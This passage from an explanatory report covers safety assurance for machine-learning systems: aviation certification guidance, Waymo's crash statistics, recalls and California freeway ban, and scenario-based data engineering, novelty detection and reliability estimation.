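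In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) raise the more practical objection that EASA gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about operations into the evidence that learning assurance requires. For example, a manufacturer may know that its aircraft will land in haze but still have to decide what range of visibility to specify, how many images to collect at each visibility level, and how much accuracy the detector may lose.

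Researchers are also looking for a route to the most critical functions. For the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, studied a hypothetical system that uses camera images to align an aircraft with the runway's centre line after touchdown. They organised the safety argument around three "overarching properties":

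- Intent: the specified behaviour is what the people involved actually need.
- Correctness: the product behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product beyond what the specification requires does no unacceptable harm.

Innocuity is particularly hard to establish for a neural network, because unwanted behaviour may be spread over the same parameters that produce the wanted behaviour. Paul and colleagues therefore connect the network's possible failures to hazards for the whole aircraft and add requirements to limit them, including one on the flight management system that uses the network's outputs. They assigned the system to Level A for research purposes. They acknowledge that the method needs further work, and they have not shown that a real network can meet the target for catastrophic failures.

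### The state of the rules in late 2026

ED-324 was still a draft in late October 2026, when EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave 31 December 2026 as its target publication date. An earlier version of the page had given the end of 2025, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026. It was then working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and inviting more through EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) in June 2027.

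The delays matter because EASA wants the standard to support its own rules, which the EU AI Act requires. EASA published its first proposal for these rules in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also extended its draft technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, in which a person may be absent during the operation. Consultation on that draft closed in August.

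Manufacturers can apply for approval before the rules are final. EASA can set special conditions for a project, and the FAA can agree on how a product will satisfy existing regulations. Collins Aerospace used the FAA's process for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company described the network, its operational domain, and its training data and process, and supplied test results. The FAA approved this way of showing compliance at Level D and did not relax the usual requirements for that level.

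The altitude adviser is an easier case than a runway detector. A pilot decides whether to follow each recommendation, and the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm. As with ACAS Xu, engineers can compare the network's outputs with the original algorithm's, which they cannot do for a runway detector.

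## Waymo's crash record, recalls and freeway ban

Aviation regulators still keep learned components out of functions where a failure could be catastrophic, but on American roads, cars that depend partly on learned models already carry passengers without a driver. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs such robotaxis in more than a dozen US cities. Its crash statistics are much better than those of human drivers, but its cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into freeway construction zones. In November 2026, California barred them from its freeways unless they have a human driver. Waymo has not said in its recall reports whether these faults were in learned components, so the faults are evidence about the driving system as a whole.

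### Crash rates by severity

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles (95 percent interval) | Human rate per million miles | Reduction (95 percent interval) |
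|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99) |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as error bars on a chart, so the intervals above come from applying its stated method, the exact Poisson interval, to the crash counts implied by its published percentages. For three serious crashes, the lower limit is 0.62, the expected number of crashes at which the chance of seeing three or more is 2.5 percent. The upper limit is 8.8, at which the chance of seeing three or fewer is 2.5 percent. Dividing both limits by 271.3 gives the rates. Even the upper limit is far below the number of serious crashes human drivers would have had.

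The count of three could still rise, because Waymo counts a crash in this category only if the police report records a serious injury or a death, and it marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report before publication.

The advantage also varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of 169.

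### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo excludes freeways because it has driven too few miles on them for a useful comparison.

Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury to the federal government, but human drivers often don't call the police. Federal researchers estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the human rate in police records by 0.68, which raises it from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so any under-reporting of those crashes makes human drivers look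 safer than they are.

The benchmark also has to match where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive 20 percent of their miles downtown. Their average is 2.8. If robotaxis drive 70 percent of their miles downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. Waymo reweights the human figures this way, using small map areas. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages. None of the five cities gets much snow, so neither the robotaxi figures nor the human ones cover driving in it.

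Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. Waymo counts each of its cars that crashes, so it also has to count each human-driven car that crashes. National statistics usually count crashes, which involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's rate with them would make its cars look almost twice as bad as they are.

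The human drivers in the benchmark include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo defends including them because it wants to measure how its cars change safety on today's roads. The comparison does not show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, accounted for under-reporting by removing minor incidents from the companies' crash reports instead of adding unreported crashes to the human record. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024. They found that 22 percent met that standard, including 64 in which a Waymo car was driving itself with no human driver.

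Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than human drivers' rate in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The overall rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate, but IIHS warns that the sample was relatively small. For example, if Waymo had two crashes when 1.92 were expected at the human rate, its rate would also be 4 percent higher, but the 95 percent interval would run from 87 percent below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there.

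Waymo's measured safety advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on which crashes researchers count. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in the city, while IIHS found only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes, many of which damage only property. Waymo's benchmark also gives extra weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Both comparisons favour Waymo, but the two figures are not interchangeable.

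The study's method was independent, but its mileage data came from Waymo. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. IIHS president David Harkey said the current reporting system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

### What the mileage can say about deaths

In 2016, RAND Corporation researchers applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars and argued that test-driving alone could not establish how often they would kill people. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* makes the same calculation, using a round figure of one fatal crash per 100 million miles for human drivers. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, at 95 percent confidence, that its fatal crash rate is no higher than that.

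Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to that distance. At the human rate, a fleet would have an average of 2.7 fatal crashes over those miles and a 6.6 percent chance of none. Even a record with no fatal crashes would therefore fall just short of the usual 95 percent standard. One fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 470 million miles, and two to 630 million.

Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category in its headline statistics, because it considers the mileage too low for a significant result. It includes them in the "serious injury or death" count, so at most three of the crashes in that count were fatal.

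Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is no worse than the human one. With a count of *n* crashes, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 1.96/√*n* of the rate. A 20 percent margin therefore requires about 96 crashes, or 9.6 billion miles at the human rate. Waymo drove roughly 170 million miles in the year to June 2026 and would need more than 50 years at that pace. A fleet safer than human drivers would need even longer because it would have fewer crashes to count.

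Both calculations rest on generous assumptions. Koopman points out that his calculation treats the software as fixed, although any update can introduce a new defect. He also notes that the average human driver's car is about 12 years old, so Waymo's newer vehicles give it some advantage. The human rate also covers all kinds of roads, while Waymo's figures cover city streets.

Waymo also offers evidence from simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put the company's software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how faithfully the simulator reproduces the software's behaviour on a real road. They also cover only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers already cause, not any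 new kinds that a robotaxi might cause.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers must stop and wait when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign to let children on or off. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, NHTSA reasoned that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

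Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to stop the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After this change, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The problem required both the feature and the change. Waymo does not describe how either works, so the fault may have been in a learned model, in ordinary code, or in how the two interacted.

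The first known case of a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus came on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, then decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) quotes a statement by Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña. He cited the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries but added that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

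Austin's school district had counted 19 violations that school year. According to The Robot Report, five of them came after Waymo told the district that software updates would solve the problem. In one case, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

The violations continued after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The software update had addressed a wrong priority between two rules, and it could not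 have prevented the assistant's wrong answer.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed. The public version of the filing does not give the total number of incidents.

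Without that total, nobody outside the company can tell whether the update helped. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the two months before the update was complete and 15 in the ten months after. Most incidents would have come after the update, but the monthly number would have fallen from 5 to 1.5, and the rate per mile would have fallen further because the fleet grew. A statistician would call that a substantial improvement, but an engineer checking the requirement to wait for every school bus would find that the cars still did not meet it.

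### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. On two days in April 2026, six of its cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

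Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two causes, which could apply separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A software update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in such a zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software.

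On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from driverless operation and testing on all the state's freeways from 11 November. Its spokesperson called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). He stressed that the incursions came after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026).

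Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway trips in its other markets but continued to operate on surface streets. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Later that month, Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that figure is from the June recall.

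| Recall | Behaviour | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving on past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | Software update, complete before the filing |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update and changes to operations |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a remedy |
| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software update, in place before the filing |

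The first November recall covers eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries in any of them. By the zero-failure rule, eleven incidents without a collision are too few to rule out a collision risk of up to about 24 percent per incident, even if the incidents were independent.

Keeping the cars off freeways is a reliable remedy because it removes those roads from the operational domain. Waymo took a similar step after a car risked driving into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA recorded that the company tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

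### A low average with a recurring failure

Waymo's crash rate and its recalls are compatible because they measure different things. Its cars drove past school buses and into construction zones without hitting anyone, so those incidents added nothing to the crash count. The comparison with human drivers would also have excluded any freeway crashes.

A dangerous failure in a rare scenario can also have almost no effect on the average crash rate. Suppose Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and wrongly drive past one in a hundred. Over 271.3 million miles, that would be about 27,000 encounters and 271 violations. If one violation in a thousand injured a child, the expected number of injury crashes would rise from 183 to 183.3. That difference would be too small to detect in crash statistics, but any school district would consider 271 violations unacceptable.

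Waymo also pools the miles of all its software releases, because each release alone would have too few crashes to analyze. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was better than human drivers. At Waymo's recent pace, that would take about a month. The same test for deaths would take almost two years, and Waymo will have replaced the software by then. The release that caused the school-bus fault was in wide use for about two months.

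Waymo's cars also run the same software, so a fault in one can recur in the others. On 18 May, seven of them entered closed lanes. When a human driver misreads a line of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly, but a regulator who sees one Waymo car make that mistake has good reason to expect others to repeat it.

### Confirming a repair

When a fault is in a readable rule, an engineer can often show why a patch works. After the school-bus remedy, the software no longer ranked getting out of another vehicle's way above waiting for the bus. If that ranking is an explicit rule in the code, reviewers can check that it holds whenever the software has identified an active school bus.

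A rule like this helps only if the car recognises the bus. If a learned model fails to recognise it, there is no faulty line of code to correct, so engineers retrain the model on more pictures of school buses and measure how often it still fails. They can replay the recorded incidents in simulation, but passing those tests shows only that the new version handles those scenes or very similar ones. To claim at 95 percent confidence that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 ends in a violation, they need about 3,000 representative encounters without a violation. Assuming one encounter per 10,000 miles, an invented figure, that would take 30 million miles, or about nine weeks of Waymo's driving.

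Repeated encounters with one construction site, like images from a single runway approach, count for little more than one sample. Crews can arrange cones, signs, barriers and vehicles in very many ways.

Retraining can change every parameter, so the team also has to repeat its tests on pedestrians, cyclists and everything else. The school-bus fault appeared when a change in one part of the system affected a feature that had worked before.

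Another difficulty is that several faults can produce the same behaviour. The car in Austin passed a bus in January for a reason unrelated to the one Waymo had fixed. In its June recall, Waymo listed two possible causes for driving into construction zones, and repairing one would have left the other in place. Both learned and conventional components can have this problem.

### Whether the average should decide

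Waymo and some safety researchers disagree about how much the low crash rate should count. Waymo argues that road crashes injure and kill people every day, and that its cars have far fewer of them. If its figures are right, human drivers covering the same 271.3 million miles would have had 841 more crashes with injuries, including 55 more that were serious or fatal. Waymo also cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

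On this view, illegally passing a school bus matters to the extent that it raises the chance of hurting somebody. If a regulator took the whole fleet off the road because of such violations, passengers would go back to human drivers, some of whom also pass school buses illegally, and more people would probably be hurt. Those people would be just as real, even though nobody could name them in advance.

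In the preface to his book *Embodied AI Safety*, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *A statistic is as a statistic does*, Koopman argues that there is "a lot more to safety than low enough statistical rates of harm". His examples include robotaxis that blocked fire engines, caused trouble at emergency scenes and, in one case, drove on after running over a pedestrian. A car that crashes less often can still break rules that other people rely on. Construction workers behind a row of cones need to know that traffic will stay on the other side, and they can't tell that from an average over all of a city's streets.

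Benjamin Recht, whose team built the new ImageNet test sets, makes a more general point in his essay *The Actuary's Final Word*, which the same post discusses. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in the 1950s that statistical formulas diagnose patients better than doctors do. Recht replies that Meehl decided the result in advance by scoring both on averages over a few well-defined outcomes, because a method that optimises the average will win if only the average matters. But people choose that measure, and they don't have to judge individual decisions by it.

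The same reasoning applies to crash rates, although Recht's argument does not make the average unimportant. Anyone who sets it aside should be willing to say how many additional injuries they would accept for the sake of predictable behaviour. But an average compares fleets only by their totals, so it does not show whether risk has moved from one group of people to another. A fleet could hit fewer pedestrians overall but more children near school buses, and people who rely on the average should say whether they would accept that.

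Regulators can usually restrict where or when a fleet drives without shutting it down. California kept Waymo's cars off freeways, where the failures had recurred and the company had not published a comparison with human drivers, but let them continue on surface streets, where their crash record is strong. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools only during the times when children were arriving or leaving. Such restrictions keep most of the safety benefit seen in the fleet's average crash record. A freeway ban may make passengers less safe if they travel the same routes with human drivers instead, but nobody yet has enough data to measure this effect.

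### How a safety case combines the evidence

Before each release, Waymo uses a process that includes a safety case to judge whether its cars are safe enough. It does not treat the crash statistics as proof that they are. The safety case's top-level claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. To support it, engineers identify possible hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour or the way the company runs the service, set acceptance criteria for each, and collect evidence that the release meets them. Some tests compare the software with a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the road, a stricter standard than the average driver in the crash statistics.

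The crash record then serves as a check on the process. If cars that passed crashed more than expected, something would be wrong with the criteria or the tests. Waymo also says that good results increase confidence that the process will work in new areas. Good results are weaker evidence of that, just as eight good aircraft programs do not guarantee a ninth. A record from surface streets could not show that the process had prepared the cars for freeway construction zones.

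UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, is also built around a safety case. It does not set a maximum crash rate or require a certain number of test miles. After release, developers have to keep checking that the claims in their safety case remain true, using safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims.

One claim might be that a car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus turns its signals off. Before release, the engineering evidence would include the written requirement, a review of the priority rules, and tests with buses at different distances and angles. The statistical evidence would include the error rate of the model that recognises the signals. After release, the indicator could be the number of violations per thousand encounters, and even one violation would lead to an investigation. The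 car that drove on too early on 22 September 2025 would have triggered that investigation even without a crash, a citation or a visible change in the injury rate.

The indicator covers only claims that somebody thought to make. A team with claims about signs and cones but none about police officers slowing traffic would have had nothing to measure about those officers until the video from Highway 280 appeared. The team could then add a claim, but would still have to decide how many encounters without a failure are enough to support it.

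Waymo faces that decision in California, where the ban will remain until the company shows that its corrective action is effective. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. This lets the company record new encounters while putting road workers in less danger. But whenever the specialist takes over, Waymo will have to use simulation to estimate what the car would have done alone.

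## The National Academies' proposal to engineer data scenario by scenario

Waymo's low overall crash rate did not prevent repeated failures around school buses and road works. The National Academies committee wants engineers to close such gaps during development. It proposes giving up a standard assumption of machine learning, that training data and future inputs all come from one fixed distribution. Engineers would instead divide the operational domain into scenarios, limit the error rate in each, and collect the data needed to stay within those limits. Dietterich (2025), an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, develops the same approach in his talk *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*

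Ordinary training minimises the average error, so rare conditions have little effect on it. If 90 percent of a pedestrian detector's training pictures show clear days and 1 percent show night, cutting the clear-day error rate by 0.1 percentage points improves the average as much as cutting the night error rate by 9 percentage points.

The committee found that current learned components "fall short of safety-critical standards" (Finding 3-8). Their statistical assumptions discount rare events, and they cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. Engineers must therefore redesign them "to maintain verified levels of accuracy throughout their entire OD" (operational domain).

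Finding 3-7 is that the validity of learned components rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, particularly for detecting novelty and departures from the operational domain. The main assumption is that the training data covers "all important directions of variation" along which such inputs will arise. Engineers are therefore supposed to verify accuracy throughout the domain, but some of the evidence will exist only once the system is in use.

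### Setting targets and sizing the data

The first step is to divide the whole operational domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a crosswalk or merging onto a freeway. A scenario can also specify the weather, parked vehicles or cyclists. The catalogue should include any deliberate attacks that the system must withstand. A catalogue is easier to complete for a warehouse robot than for a car.

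Each scenario then gets an accuracy target that depends on how much harm an error could do. Dietterich uses the example of a truck on a freeway when another vehicle cuts in from the left, with an acceptable risk of one death in 100 million hours. To turn this into a target, suppose that vehicles cut in twice an hour and that one mishandled cut-in in 1,000 kills somebody. The truck may then mishandle at most this share of cut-ins:

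10⁻⁸ / (2 × 0.001) = 5 × 10⁻⁶, or five in a million.

If only one mishandled cut-in in 100,000 were fatal, the limit would be 100 times looser. A longer following distance could make errors less likely to be fatal, so the team can choose between collecting more data and making the truck drive more cautiously.

To estimate how much data a target requires, the team trains the model on growing amounts of data and plots its accuracy. This learning curve often follows a simple law. Suppose the pedestrian detector has a 20 percent error rate at night after training on 1,000 night pictures, and 10 percent after 4,000. If the error keeps halving whenever the data quadruples, reaching 0.5 percent, one-fortieth of the original error, takes 40², or 1,600, times as many pictures, for a total of 1.6 million.

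The curve may flatten before then. If parked cars completely hide 1 percent of pedestrians from the camera, more pictures will not bring the error rate below 1 percent. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or missing information. The committee distinguishes it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data. A flat curve suggests that the team should look for a better sensor, fix wrong labels or take the scenario out of the operational domain.

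### Independent tests and a search for failures

A separate team should write its own data requirements and collect its own verification data. If several teams independently arrive at similar requirements, that is some evidence that the requirements are right. The verification team also checks whether the model has learned shortcuts. One model relied on snow in the background to distinguish bears from dogs, a mistake testers can expose by changing the backgrounds.

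Under the zero-failure rule, a team that tests about 600 independent pictures from a scenario and finds no errors can be 95 percent confident that the scenario's error rate is below 0.5 percent. To be 95 percent confident about all scenarios at once, the team must make each test stricter. Each scenario needs about 820 error-free pictures if there are three scenarios, and about 2,000 if there are a thousand, for a total of about 2 million.

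Random pictures from a scenario may miss its worst cases, so engineers also search for failures. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a program that takes a recorded drive and changes how other vehicles accelerate and turn. It simulates what the car's laser scanner would have recorded, runs the complete driving system, and keeps the changes that cause the most trouble. Collisions rose by 376 percent. After retraining on the original data plus the new cases, they fell to 17.7 percent of cases. These rates are much higher than in normal driving because the program looks for difficult situations. Dietterich leaves open how much further rounds would help.

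He also proposes checking how the model behaves between its training examples. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are neighbouring examples and *f* is the model's output, the check finds the largest value of

|*f*(*αx*₁ + (1 − *α*)*x*₂) − (*αf*(*x*₁) + (1 − *α*)*f*(*x*₂))|

for any *α* from 0 to 1. This is the greatest distance between the model's output and a straight line joining its two known outputs. Suppose a model correctly estimates the distance to a pedestrian at 20 and 40 metres, but outputs 55 metres for the scene halfway between. The straight line gives 30, so the gap is 25 metres. The team simulates that scene, labels it, retrains the model and searches again.

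The halfway scene has to come from averaging descriptions, such as positions and speeds, because averaging two photographs produces only a blur. Dietterich warns that existing methods for finding the largest gap may not work on large networks. A large gap is not always a mistake, because a decision to brake may have to change abruptly.

### A limit that holds for any mix

If the team succeeds, the earlier problem of a changing scenario mix disappears. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the shares of clear days, rain and night, and *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ the error rates. If every error rate is below 0.5 percent, then

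*p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + *p*₃*e*₃ < 0.5% × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃) = 0.5%,

because the shares add up to one. The original detector's total rose about sixfold from summer to winter, mainly because of its 20 percent error rate at night. With error rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.45 percent, the same change of season raises the total only from 0.13 to 0.20 percent. Even if the car drove only at night, the total would be 0.45 percent.

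The same argument applies to risk if the team multiplies each error rate by the severity of the harm. The National Academies committee asks researchers to create public data sets for building models that stay within a risk limit across a range of scenario mixes. It warns that a single model built to handle every mix may be so conservative that it performs poorly. For example, a car that brakes for every shadow would rarely fail to stop for a pedestrian but would be almost useless. The committee suggests combining several models or switching between them as conditions change, but considers this a matter for research.

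The guarantee also assumes that the mix of conditions within each scenario stays the same. Suppose the detector's night error rate is 0.1 percent on lit streets and 8 percent on unlit ones. If unlit streets make up 5 percent of night driving, the average night error rate is about 0.5 percent. If the company expands into the countryside and that share rises to 30 percent, the average rises to about 2.5 percent. The team could make unlit streets a separate scenario, but a change in how often the detector encounters dark clothing or wet roads can also shift the error rate within a scenario.

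### Where the team still needs a distribution

A limit on the share of errors does not show how often the system will hurt someone. In the truck example, the target would be twice as strict if vehicles cut in four times an hour. The team therefore needs frequencies to set the targets, and again to estimate the risk of the finished system. Dietterich recommends simulating many failures and reweighting them by how often their circumstances occur, as in the runway detector study. In that study, 57.2 percent of the search's samples were in failure regions, but the estimated failure probability in operation was 0.58 percent.

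Calibration also depends on how often each scenario occurs. A model's stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, predictions made with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. The committee wants calibrated confidence so that a car can slow down or take a closer look when confidence is low. Suppose a detector's predictions at 90 percent confidence are right 95 percent of the time by day and 70 percent at night. If four-fifths of these predictions are made by day, they are right 90 percent of the time overall. If only half are, they are right 82.5 percent of the time, but the car still responds as if they were 90 percent reliable.

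Calibrating separately for each scenario would solve this problem. It takes relatively little data, but the data must closely resemble the system's inputs in use. A car can keep recalibrating its forecasts of where pedestrians will go, because within seconds its sensors record where they went. The correct diagnoses needed to recalibrate a lung-scan model may take months.

### Novelty detectors

The guarantee covers only scenarios in the catalogue. If 2 percent of pictures show unforeseen snow, as in the earlier example, the total error rate could reach 0.98 × 0.5 + 2 = 2.49 percent. The committee therefore wants every learned component to have a novelty detector that raises an alarm when the component's answer cannot be relied on.

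This detector has to be very good. Let *p* be the share of novel pictures and *m* the share of those that the novelty detector misses. In the worst case, the model is wrong about every novel picture that gets through, so the total error rate can be as high as

(1 − *p*) × 0.5% + *p* × *m*.

For this to stay within 0.5 percent, *m* must be at most 0.5 percent, no matter how rare novelty is. Even if 90 percent of the snow pictures were caught, the total could still reach 0.69 percent.

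Neural networks are poorly suited to detecting novelty because they learn only the features that help with their training task. A network trained to tell cars from bicycles may never learn the features that distinguish a one-wheeled electric board. In an experiment that Dietterich describes, a network learned six of the ten CIFAR-10 image classes and then received pictures from the other four. Training had moved the known classes away from the centre of the network's internal representation space. Most of the new pictures stayed near the centre, where a detector could identify them as new, but many landed among pictures of known classes. Training on much broader data has greatly improved detection, but Dietterich says no method can guarantee to detect all novelty.

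Testing a novelty detector is awkward because developers who can collect a novel input will usually want to train on it. They can hold some back, perhaps wheelchairs, horses and scooters, and measure how many the detector catches. To show a miss rate below 0.5 percent, the detector would have to catch 600 independent novelties without a miss. Six hundred pictures of one horse would not count as independent, because they all test the same kind of novelty. Even 600 different kinds would be enough only if they were representative of the novelties still to come, and according to Finding 3-7, nobody can check that in advance.

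Detecting departures from the operational domain is somewhat easier because engineers have written down its boundary. They can collect examples of fog, darkness and other conditions just outside it, and train a classifier to recognise them. But a classifier that uses a camera to detect fog can also make mistakes. Making it more sensitive catches more departures but causes more false alarms.

### Reliability from small cells

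Dong and colleagues combine the two treatments by dividing the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer. They estimate the probability *λ* that the model misclassifies the next input as

*λ* = Σ *Op*ᵢ × *λ*ᵢ,

where *Op*ᵢ is the probability, according to the operational profile, that the input falls in cell *i*, and *λ*ᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong.

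They demonstrated the method on points in a square that belong to two classes. The closest points from different classes were 0.004013 apart, so they divided the square into cells 0.004 wide, giving a 250 × 250 grid of 62,500 cells. They estimated how common each cell was by smoothing the collected data, then tested the model on random points within it. If a cell contained labelled data, they took the correct answer from the label, and if it contained none, they used the model's own majority answer. They counted all the model's answers as wrong in cells with conflicting labels.

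The average error rate across cells was 0.30 percent. Weighting by the operational profile raised it to 0.49 percent, because the model made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also common. The model's error rate on an ordinary held-out test was 1.80 percent.

Dong and colleagues attribute the low cell average to the model's robustness, but their way of labelling empty cells also favours the model. If the model is wrong throughout an empty cell, the majority answer is wrong too, and the cell gets a perfect score. They acknowledge that this labelling fails where the model performs very badly. Their formula and listed variance give an upper bound of about 0.88 percent, not the published 0.4899 percent, so at least one of the published numbers appears to be wrong.

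Photographs have far too many possible cells to test, so the researchers compress each image to a few numbers, estimate frequencies from those numbers, and test a random sample of cells. Training on deliberately altered pictures improved estimated reliability on two image benchmarks and in a simulated underwater vehicle. In a ground vehicle that detected traffic signs, the same kind of training cut average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81. The researchers warn that such a large loss may outweigh the gain in robustness.

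The method assumes that the collected data reflects real use. Often it doesn't, because developers deliberately gather similar numbers of examples from each class. The team can correct the weights with unlabelled data from operation, but that does not reveal the right answers in cells where it has no labelled data.

### CUBICS and performance by situation

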